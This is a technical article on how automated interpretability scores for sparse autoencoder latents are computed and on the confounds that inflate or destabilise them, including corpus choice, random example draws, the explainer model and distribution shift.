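# Confounds That Inflate Interpretability Scores for Language Model Features

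## How a feature gets an interpretability score

An interpretability score measures how well a short written description of one unit inside a language model predicts when that unit is active. Automated interpretability, or "autointerpretability", produces these scores with little human labour. One language model writes the description, and a second uses it to make predictions that researchers can check. Researchers apply this procedure mostly to sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a language model's internal activity into thousands or millions of units, far more than people could label by hand. They use the average score to compare sparse autoencoders, and often also as evidence that the units are meaningful. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), these scores are researchers' main tool for assessing how interpretable such units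 are.

### Activations inside a language model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token enters the model as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes in this vector and adds its output to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and they call the vector at a particular layer and token an activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small open model used in many interpretability experiments, an activation vector in the residual stream has 512 entries.

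*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains why single neurons, the individual numbers that a layer computes, tend to be hard to interpret. Many are polysemantic, meaning they are active in several unrelated contexts, so no short description fits them. One hypothesis is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons and gives each feature a direction in the space of activation vectors instead of its own neuron. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so in a larger set some directions must overlap. This overlap causes little interference when few of the features are present at once. In the residual stream, there is also little reason to expect features to line up with individual entries of the vector.

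### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $h$ consisting mostly of zeros, and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original from $h$. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give the standard form:

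$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the offsets $b_E$ and $b_D$ to minimize $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the entries of $h$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Some newer designs drop the second term and keep only the few largest entries.

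Each entry of $h$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_D$ is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. Here, "latent" means a unit of the SAE, and "feature" means the property of the model or text that the unit is said to represent. Many papers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that the latent represents the property, even though the score is supposed to establish that.

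An SAE's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Dividing L0 by width gives the average activation density, the share of tokens on which a latent is active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) examines an SAE with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 51 for Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. The average latent in this SAE is therefore active on roughly four tokens in ten thousand.

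The training objective rewards accurate and sparse reconstructions, but it doesn't require latents to correspond to anything a person could name. Karvonen and colleagues note that an SAE with infinite width and an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every vector perfectly and still offer no insight into the model. Researchers therefore need another way to find out whether latents are interpretable, and they most often use the interpretability score.

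### The scoring pipeline

The method predates SAEs. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced it at OpenAI for single neurons, using GPT-4 both to write the descriptions and to make the predictions. The work covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, just over 1,000 neurons received a description that scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Cunningham and colleagues then applied the procedure to SAE latents and found higher average scores than for neurons, random directions or components from two standard statistical decompositions, though the advantage shrank towards the last layers. In July 2024 EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, replaced the prediction step with cheaper tests, and Paulo and colleagues extended that work to millions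 of latents.

The details differ from one study to the next, but the order of the steps has stayed the same:

1. **Collect activations.** The researcher runs the model and the SAE over a body of text, the evaluation corpus, and records where each latent is active and how strongly. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens.
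2. **Choose examples.** For each latent, the researcher picks some passages for writing the description and others for testing it. Paulo and colleagues drew 40 passages of 32 tokens for the first purpose, while Cunningham and colleagues took 5 of the 20 fragments with the highest activations.
3. **Write the description.** The explainer, a language model, receives the passages with the active tokens between delimiters and the activation strengths listed underneath. Its instructions are to return one concise statement of the pattern. Paulo and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B; a stronger explainer usually earns somewhat higher scores.
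4. **Predict.** The scorer, also a language model, receives the description and the held-out passages without the activations, and predicts where the latent is active. For their comparisons of settings, Paulo and colleagues tested each latent on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages.
5. **Score and average.** The researcher compares the predictions with the real activations, which gives one score per latent, and takes the mean over a sample of latents. SAEBench samples 1,000 latents per SAE.

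The passages in step 4 have to be different from those in step 3, since a description could otherwise score well by fitting quirks of a few examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is stricter than most work and takes the two sets from separate articles, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. The average in step 5 covers only latents that were active often enough to test, which published tables rarely show. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, skipped any latent with fewer than 20 usable fragments among 50,000.

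### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The original test is simulation. The scorer predicts an activation for every token of the test passages, and the simulation score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real values. With $a_t$ for the real activation on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ for the predicted one, and bars for the means over all tokens of all test passages together,

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

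A score of 1 means that predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real activations, and a score of 0 means that the two have no linear relation. Multiplying all predictions by a positive constant leaves $r$ unchanged, so the scorer can use any convenient scale, usually 0 to 10. The test passages normally mix strongly activating passages with random ones. Cunningham and colleagues used five of each, 640 tokens in all, because a purely random sample of that size would contain strong activations of only the most common latents.

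Simulation is expensive because the scorer must make a prediction for every token in each passage. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B would cost about $18,700 if the model writes out its predictions token by token. A faster variant would cost $3,600 but requires access to the scorer's internal probabilities. Their two main alternatives, detection and fuzzing, would cost $588 and $676, respectively.

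Both alternatives treat the description as a classifier. EleutherAI illustrates the idea with a latent that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" has high recall (it covers most of the text on which the latent is active) but low precision (much of the text it covers does not activate the latent). The description "stop after don't" has high precision but low recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't".

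Detection tests whether a description identifies the right kind of passage. The scorer reads whole passages and uses the description to judge whether the latent is active anywhere in each one. Fuzzing tests whether the description identifies the right tokens. The scorer reads passages in which some tokens are marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In correctly marked passages, the marks are on the tokens where the latent is active. In the others, EleutherAI's first version marked a similar number of randomly chosen inactive tokens.

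Three different statistics can summarise the answers, and published work uses all of them. Let $TP$ and $FN$ be the numbers of positive items that the scorer gets right and wrong, and $TN$ and $FP$ the same for negative items. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FN+TN+FP}, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Accuracy and balanced accuracy agree when there are as many positive as negative items. Otherwise, a scorer can raise its accuracy by guessing the more common answer. EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy for detection on 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages per latent. Answering "yes" every time would have given a balanced accuracy of 0.5 but an accuracy of 0.71. SAEBench reports plain accuracy on 14 sequences, of which 10 are random and 4 activate the latent. If the latent is inactive on all the random sequences,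 answering "no" every time would give an accuracy of about 0.71, so 0.5 is too low a baseline for SAEBench's detection scores.

Accuracy and balanced accuracy need a yes or a no. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses the scorer's degree of confidence instead. If $s_i^+$ is the confidence on positive item $i$ and $s_j^-$ the confidence on negative item $j$, with $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative items, then

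$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ > s_j^-] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ = s_j^-]\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. This is the probability that a random positive item ranks above a random negative one, with ties counting half, and chance is 0.5. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* the confidence is the log odds that the scorer assigns to "yes" over "no".

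### A worked example

All numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an SAE latent is active on 3 tokens in 10,000. The explainer receives 40 passages in which most of the marked tokens are words like "rain", "drizzle" and "downpour", with a few weaker activations on "umbrella". It returns the description "words for rain".

For simulation, the scorer predicts activations on two short held-out fragments:

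| Token | Heavy | rain | fell | all | night | She | took | an | umbrella | home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Predicted | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The means are 1.4 and 1.2, and the formula gives $63.2/\sqrt{64.4 \times 89.6} \approx 0.83$. The description gets this high simulation score despite missing "umbrella" completely, because the one large activation on "rain" outweighs everything else.

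In a detection example, a scorer sees four activating and six non-activating passages and estimates the probability that each one activates the feature. It gives the activating passages 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30 (a passage about an umbrella), and the others 0.60 (a snowstorm), 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.02. With a cut-off at 0.5, it classifies three of the four activating passages and five of the six non-activating ones correctly, so accuracy is 0.80 and balanced accuracy is 0.79. AUROC is 0.96 because the activating passage ranks higher in 23 of the 24 possible pairs, all except the umbrella and the snowstorm. The reported score for the same ten answers can therefore be 0.79 or 0.96, depending on the metric.

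In fuzzing, the scorer might see four correctly marked passages and four wrongly marked ones. It accepts three of the correct ones, rejects the fourth because "umbrella" is not a word for rain, and rejects all the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 0.88. The researcher repeats the whole procedure for the other latents in the sample and reports the mean.

Real latents can show much wider gaps between the three tests. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent with a fuzzing score of 0.9 and a detection score of 0.43. Its description, about verbs that link a subject to further information, fits the right tokens but is too vague about the passages where they occur. Another latent, for web addresses with query parameters, has a fuzzing score of 0.97 and a simulation score of 0.19, because simulation requires the scorer to find the exact part of the address where the latent is active. Across 800 descriptions,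 the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing scores and 0.44 for detection scores.

### Agreement with human ratings

The best argument for trusting these scores is that they agree fairly well with human ratings. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well a description fitted a given passage, on a four-point scale from "not related" to a description that accounts for the activation of the tokens. The ratings covered 81 descriptions and 700 passages, with at least five passages per average. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between the average human rating and the automatic score was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Paulo and colleagues recommend fuzzing and detection largely because they are much cheaper than simulation. Two still cheaper scores did much worse, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.32.

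However, the sample is small. With 81 descriptions, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, so the order of the three is uncertain. The raters also judged only whether a description fit a passage, not whether the latent represented a single thing or how the language model came to have it.

### Confounds and the claims a score can support

A confound is anything that raises or lowers a score other than the property the score is meant to measure. It may lie in the corpus, the latent, the way the test items are built, or the models that write and judge the descriptions. Van der Ben and colleagues distinguish unreliable scores, which change when the researcher repeats the evaluation with slightly different settings, from scores that are reliable but not valid, which consistently measure the wrong thing. Whether an influence counts as a confound depends on the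 claim the score is supposed to support, and papers use scores to support at least three different claims.

**The description predicts when the latent is active.** This is the claim closest to what the pipeline measures. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define the goal of a description as giving people an approximation of the function from input to activation. A high score supports the claim only if it depends on the description. When Paulo and colleagues paired latents with random descriptions, the median fuzzing and detection scores fell to 0.51, from about 0.75 with the real ones, so the description did matter in their tests. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, also requires the scorer to outperform every rule that uses only the layout of the test items. Oikarinen and colleagues found that testing on a mix of top and random passages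 makes correlation favour descriptions that are too general. They think this explains why some GPT-4 descriptions of neurons with very high simulation scores did poorly on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

A high score doesn't show that a latent tracks one coherent concept, because a description can predict activations well while combining several unrelated ones. Among the first five latents that Cunningham and colleagues list for one SAE, the highest-scoring, at 0.57, is described as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. A latent whose effect is easy to state can also score low. Paulo and colleagues found one that causes the model to produce words connected with reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6.

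**The language model learned that thing in training.** The scores are interesting mostly because of this claim, but no step in the pipeline tests it. The score compares a description with activations, wherever they came from, and as Chen notes, SAEs on transformers with random weights also score well. Nor does the score test whether the model uses what the latent tracks. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) separates the claim that a neuron is active on all and only the text that refers to a concept from the claim that the neuron has a causal role in how the model handles that concept. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might be signalling that the next word should begin with a capital letter or might be counting sentences. The description "full stops" would be correct in both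 cases and would get the same score.

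## Choosing the text: corpus, random draws and distribution shift

The evaluation corpus determines which latents are active often enough to be scored, what the explainer writes about them, and how hard the scorer's task is. Even within one corpus, a different random choice of passages can change a latent's score considerably.

### Which latents receive a score

Rarely active latents drop out of the average score, and how many do depends on the corpus. When Paulo and colleagues ran the 131,000-latent SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of RedPajama, an average of 30% of the latents per layer were active no more than 200 times, and 15% were never active. On the Pile, a mixed collection of text that is closer to the SAEs' training data, these shares fell to 15% and 1%. By comparison, an average latent, active on about four tokens in ten thousand, would be active about 4,000 times in 10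 million tokens.

The length of the stretches of text also affects how many latents activate. The SAEs were trained on stretches of 1,024 tokens, and at that length only 5% of the latents were never active, compared with 15% at 256 tokens. Some latents probably depend on text too far back to fit in a short stretch.

Missing latents can distort comparisons between SAEs. In a smaller SAE for the same model, with about 16,000 latents, only around 10% were active fewer than 200 times on RedPajama. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE learned more latents specific to its training data. Suppose an evaluator scores only latents with at least 200 activations, and these average 0.75 in both SAEs. The published averages would then be equal. But if the missing latents would all have scored 0.5, which is chance, the averages over all latents would be 0.675 for the larger SAE and 0.725 for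 the smaller one.

Smaller corpora leave more latents with too few activations to evaluate. Van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens per corpus, about a thirtieth of Paulo and colleagues' sample. They evaluated SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model. Of 300 randomly chosen Pythia latents, 258 were active at least once on the Pile but only 215 on Wikipedia, and 190 were active on all four corpora tested. For Apertus, they had to sample 2,000 latents to find about 250 active ones. Requiring ten activating passages cut the usable latents from 258 to 143 for Pythia and from 264 to 130 for Apertus.

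### Which description the explainer writes

The best-known example of a corpus changing an interpretation predates SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early Google language model that can summarise a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences that activated it most strongly. Their 624,712 sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

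On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On the Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and opened with a date. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Each pattern was clear, and a researcher who had only one of these collections would have had no reason to doubt it.

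To measure how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators judge sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top-activating or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions in the space of sentence vectors had patterns in 82% of their top-activating sets, about the same as neurons, so a clear pattern was no evidence that the model used that direction for anything in particular.

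They give three causes. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region in each collection. Sentences with similar content also lie close together, so the ten sentences at the far end of almost any direction will resemble one another. Finally, people see patterns that aren't there, and some annotators reported almost three times as many patterns per direction as others.

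Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the frequency of common tokens rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed this pattern, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections, which is still far more than expected by chance. They advise testing every interpretation on several datasets.

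BERT's sentence vectors are not SAE latents, and the annotators saw only the top ten sentences, but van der Ben and colleagues give examples of the same thing happening to SAE latents. For one Apertus latent, the explainer's descriptions were different on each corpus: "Headings, titles, or introductory sections" on the Pile, physical properties of objects on C4 (a collection of cleaned web text), attributing statements or beliefs on Wikipedia, and assembly language on source code. The simulation scores were 0.68, 0.77, 0.82 and 0.82, so an evaluator with any one of these corpora would conclude that the latent was well described. Truncating the texts to 32 tokens, as they did, may also have contributed, because many passages were probably the openings of documents, where headings and titles are common.

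### How hard the test is

The non-activating test passages also come from the corpus, so the choice of corpus can make the test easier or harder for the same description. The description "legal language" may separate a latent's activating passages from nearly all others in a general web corpus, but in a corpus of court rulings it fits every passage and is useless for detection, even if the latent behaves the same way.

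Changing the corpus can lower one score and raise another, so whether a corpus is easier or harder depends on the score. Van der Ben and colleagues found that on Pythia, the mean simulation score fell from 0.71 on the Pile to 0.57 on source code, while the mean detection score rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

### How much scores change between corpora and draws

Van der Ben and colleagues' study is the most systematic test of these effects. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

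- the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and source code from GitHub);
- the random draw of examples (five draws of 10 passages from each latent's 100 most strongly activating ones);
- the explainer (Google's Gemini Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini);
- the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases).

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout, for simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth score, purity. For purity, it rates how clearly each passage expresses the description, and the score is high if the passages rated clearest also have the highest activations.

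Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one latent's score across conditions. An ICC of 1 means every latent keeps its score across conditions, and van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the latents show no detectable lasting difference. The table gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

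| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

All the scores except fuzzing show good agreement when only the wording changes. This agreement may be slightly overstated because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, though paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini gave similar ICCs for simulation and detection. Agreement is poor for every score when the corpus or the random draw changes.

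Their second measure concerns the latents that come out on top, which are often the ones researchers select for further study. If $T_k^A$ and $T_k^B$ are the $k$ highest-scoring latents under conditions $A$ and $B$, and $N$ is the number of latents, then

$$J_k = \frac{|T_k^A \cap T_k^B|}{|T_k^A \cup T_k^B|}, \qquad J_k^{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N-k}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{J_k}{J_k^{\text{chance}}}$$

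Two random lists would have a lift of 1. For the top ten by simulation score, the lift between corpora was 0.68 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, and the lift between draws was 0.82 and 0.97. The top ten by detection score had higher lifts between corpora, at 4.3 and 9.2, but only 2.1 and 1.0 between draws. For paraphrases, the detection lift on Pythia was 42.9, which means nine of the ten latents were shared.

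Van der Ben and colleagues report poor agreement even between the Pile and C4. Both are largely general web text, so specialised latents are unlikely to explain the disagreement. The evidence for this pair is thin, though. They cite a lift of 0.68 for the pair on both models, but their table gives 0.68 for all the corpora together on Pythia, and 0.97 for Apertus.

They also estimated how much each choice contributes to the variance, including the choice between three SAE designs. These are the percentages in their detailed table, again with Pythia first:

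| Source of variance | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Random draw | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Wording | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| SAE design | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

They conclude that pipeline choices matter more than SAE design, so two papers' scores may differ for reasons unrelated to their SAEs. The table supports this, although their main text gives some different values, such as 59% instead of 50% for the effect of the draw on Pythia's simulation scores. Their formula for the total includes differences between latents, but each column adds up to about 100% without them. The percentages therefore show how the five sources compare with one another, not how much of the overall spread in scores each one explains.

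SAE design can also matter. On Apertus, Van der Ben and colleagues report a mean detection score of 0.70 (standard deviation 0.15) for one design and 0.62 (standard deviation 0.06) for another. The gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is medium to large by the usual convention, although they describe the differences between designs as small.

On Pythia, the mean simulation scores for the five random draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If the choice of passages raised or lowered each latent's score independently, these effects would mostly cancel out over 239 latents, and the means would differ by only a few hundredths. On Apertus, which has entirely different latents, the means were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, almost the same sequence. The most likely explanation is that each draw also changed something that affected all latents at once, such as the selection or order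 of the test passages. If so, part of the variance that van der Ben and colleagues attribute to random draws comes from their particular set-up, and other pipelines may not have it.

A latent's score can vary between draws even when its description stays the same. For one Pythia latent, three of the five draws led to the description "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", with simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Checking that descriptions stay similar therefore doesn't replace repeating the scoring.

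### What a low intraclass correlation can mean

The ICC can be low because a latent's score changes a lot from one run to the next, or because the latents' true scores hardly differ. Suppose repeated scores for the same latent have a standard deviation of 0.1. The ICC is 0.5 if the latents' true scores also have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.2 if the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, even though the measurement is equally precise in both cases.

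Small true differences probably explain much of the result for detection. Van der Ben and colleagues used ten activating and ten non-activating passages per latent and asked for yes-or-no answers, so detection scores could only move in steps of 0.05. In the experiment with random draws, the standard deviation across latents was 0.05 to 0.06, about one step, which chance alone could produce. If a latent's true score is 0.62 and the scorer's errors are independent, its score on twenty such passages will have a standard deviation of roughly 0.07 to 0.11. The ICC would be close to zero even if all the descriptions were equally good.

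Van der Ben and colleagues' mean fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, whereas Paulo and colleagues' median was about 0.75. When a scorer is almost guessing, its scores reflect little real difference between latents. Van der Ben and colleagues' conclusion that fuzzing is unreliable may therefore not apply to pipelines in which the scorer does the task well.

This explanation doesn't work for simulation. Its scores vary widely across latents, and a single latent's score could change by 0.9 between draws. Part of the reason may be that the published prompt has the scorer give one number per passage instead of one per token, so the correlation is computed from few data points.

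An evaluator can separate the two causes of a low ICC by also reporting the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same latent. A standard deviation of 0.03 means the scores are precise and the latents are alike, while 0.3 means the individual scores are too noisy to be of much use.

### Why the average can stay the same

Paulo and colleagues found that changing the evaluation corpus hardly affected detection scores. The same SAE had a median score of 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile. Van der Ben and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a result about the text used to train SAEs.

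The two studies are compatible, mainly because an average can stay stable while individual scores change. If each of 500 latents has a random error of 0.1, the error in their mean is only about 0.004. In Van der Ben and colleagues' data, mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora, while the top ten latents changed almost completely. Paulo and colleagues published medians and ranges, which can't show whether the same latents scored well on both corpora.

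Their individual scores were probably also more reliable, because they tested each latent on 200 passages instead of 20. The middle half of their detection scores on RedPajama ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.16 if the distribution is roughly normal. With 200 passages and an accuracy of 0.75, the choice of test passages adds a random error of about 0.03, which gives an ICC of 0.96. With 20 passages, the error would be 0.10 and the ICC 0.73. Both ICCs would be lower if the calculation also accounted for changes in the corpus or in the examples given to the explainer.

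The medians cover only latents that were active often enough to test, and far more latents drop out on RedPajama than on the Pile. Similar medians show that the surviving latents are about equally easy to describe on both corpora, as Paulo and colleagues say, but they don't show whether this holds for the latents that dropped out.

The mean score over several hundred latents can therefore be trustworthy even when a list of the "most interpretable" latents from the same run is not.

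### Domain-specific or badly measured?

If a latent scores 0.9 on Wikipedia and 0.6 on source code, the difference may be real. For example, a latent for biographical dates has little to respond to in code. Van der Ben and colleagues make this point and warn against treating low agreement between corpora as pure noise.

Repeating the evaluation on a single corpus helps to tell the two apart. If a latent's score is stable across draws from Wikipedia and across draws from source code, but differs between the two, the latent is probably domain-specific. If the score is just as unstable within each corpus, the difference between them means little. In statistical terms, let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the reliability of the scores on corpora $A$ and $B$, as measured by repetition. The correlation an evaluator will observe between the two corpora is

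$$r_{AB} = \rho_{AB}\sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

where $\rho_{AB}$ is the correlation between the latents' true scores. With a reliability of 0.5 on both corpora, the observed correlation can't be expected to exceed 0.5, even if no latent is domain-specific.

By this standard, van der Ben and colleagues' simulation scores are no evidence of domain-specific latents, because the ICC between draws from one corpus was as low as the ICC between corpora. The detection scores on Apertus are harder to interpret, because agreement was higher between corpora (0.41) than between draws (0.07). The two experiments covered different sets of latents and chose their passages differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

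An evaluator can also write a description from one corpus and score it on another. Van der Ben and colleagues wrote a new description for each corpus and tested it on that same corpus, so their results show whether a latent can be described on each corpus, but not whether one description works on both. With two corpora, an evaluator can run all four combinations of description and test corpus. If each description scores well on its own corpus and badly on the other, the latent does different things in different kinds of text, or the explainer's examples covered only part of a broader pattern. If one description works on both, the other was probably too narrow. If neither works on source code, the latent may have no describable pattern there.

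On the Pile, the explainer described one Pythia latent as responding to bacterial species, often in the context of infection. On source code, it described the same latent as responding to computer viruses. Each description scored well in simulation on its own corpus, with 0.87 on the Pile and 0.79 on source code. Van der Ben and colleagues think the latent tracks a broader idea of viruses or infection. The description about bacteria would very likely fail on source code, and an explainer given passages from both corpora would have a better chance of finding the broader idea.

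### Latents under distribution shift

A description can also fit every passage in the corpus but be wrong about text outside it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found an example in Gemma 2 9B. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" identified English prompts containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was less active on all of them than on English, and not active at all on French. The description would score very well on an English corpus, although it should be "mentions of living rooms in English".

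The latent came from a larger experiment on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues trained some probes on SAE latents and ordinary probes on the model's activation vectors. They then tested both kinds on eight datasets with altered text, using changes such as translating the text, writing names differently, and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often did worse than the ordinary ones.

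Kantamneni and colleagues first suspected that the SAE probes relied on irrelevant latents. They had a language model rank the latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then removed the least relevant. Removing these raised AUROC by 0.02 on one dataset and 0.05 on another, but lowered it by 0.08 on a third. They concluded that the main problem was that the latents themselves responded differently to the altered text than to the original.

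*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) examined a more abstract property, whether a question can be answered from the information given. The researchers searched Gemma 2 SAEs for latents that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a standard set of questions about short passages. The best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, compared with about 0.9 for an ordinary probe. Results on other datasets varied widely. Several of the latents did well on equations with missing variables, and a few did well on another set of questions about passages, but the latents did badly on yes-or-no questions.

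For most of these datasets, the SAE contained latents that worked, but they were not the ones the search on SQuAD had found. The label "unanswerable questions" would therefore have been too broad for a top latent from that search. Ordinary probes also varied a lot across datasets, so this fragility is not unique to SAEs.

Distribution shift can also make an SAE a worse approximation of the model without changing the interpretability score at all. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, argue that a model's activation vectors lie mostly along a limited number of directions, and that these directions change with the kind of text. An SAE's decoder has directions suited to its training text. They measure the mismatch as

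$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}} \rVert_F$$

where $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ projects a vector onto the model's main directions on the new text, $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ projects it onto the decoder's main directions, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They prove that a larger mismatch allows a larger loss of information. In a small artificial network, both the mismatch and the SAE's reconstruction error grew steadily as they shifted the data further.

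Lim and colleagues' remedy rotates and refits the decoder but leaves the encoder unchanged. They tested it on GPT-2 Small with prompts designed to provoke false answers. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction changed the model's prediction loss by 0.041 before the adjustment and 0.002 after. The improvement was much smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, where the change in loss fell from 0.065 to 0.060.

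Because the encoder stayed the same, every latent was active on the same tokens with the same strength before and after. Simulation, detection and fuzzing use only those activations, so their scores would not have changed. An evaluator who scores latents on text unlike the SAE's training data should therefore also report the reconstruction error on that text.

### Choosing and reporting a corpus

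The right corpus depends on the claim. For a claim about the SAE as a whole, the best starting point is text similar to the SAE's training data, in sequences of the same length, because this leaves the fewest latents without a score. A claim about a particular use, such as monitoring a model that answers medical questions, should be tested on that kind of text. If a description is supposed to hold in general, it should also be tested, unchanged, on a second, clearly different corpus.

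An evaluator comparing SAEs or corpora should set the minimum number of activations in advance and report how many latents failed to reach it. For corpora, it also helps to report the average score of the latents that met the minimum on every corpus, so that differences in which latents are included can't change the average.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check to run before interpreting any scores. The evaluator repeats the evaluation several times, varying only one factor, by default the random draw of examples. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift for the top latents is at least 2. In their study, five draws for about 240 latents took roughly 6,000 calls to a language model.

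The ICC can miss its threshold simply because the latents are alike, and short lists can pass the lift threshold too easily. With 250 latents, two top-ten lists that share a single latent already have a lift of 2.6. For the top 50, a lift of 2 requires about 18 shared latents, compared with 10 by chance, so the longer list makes a better test.

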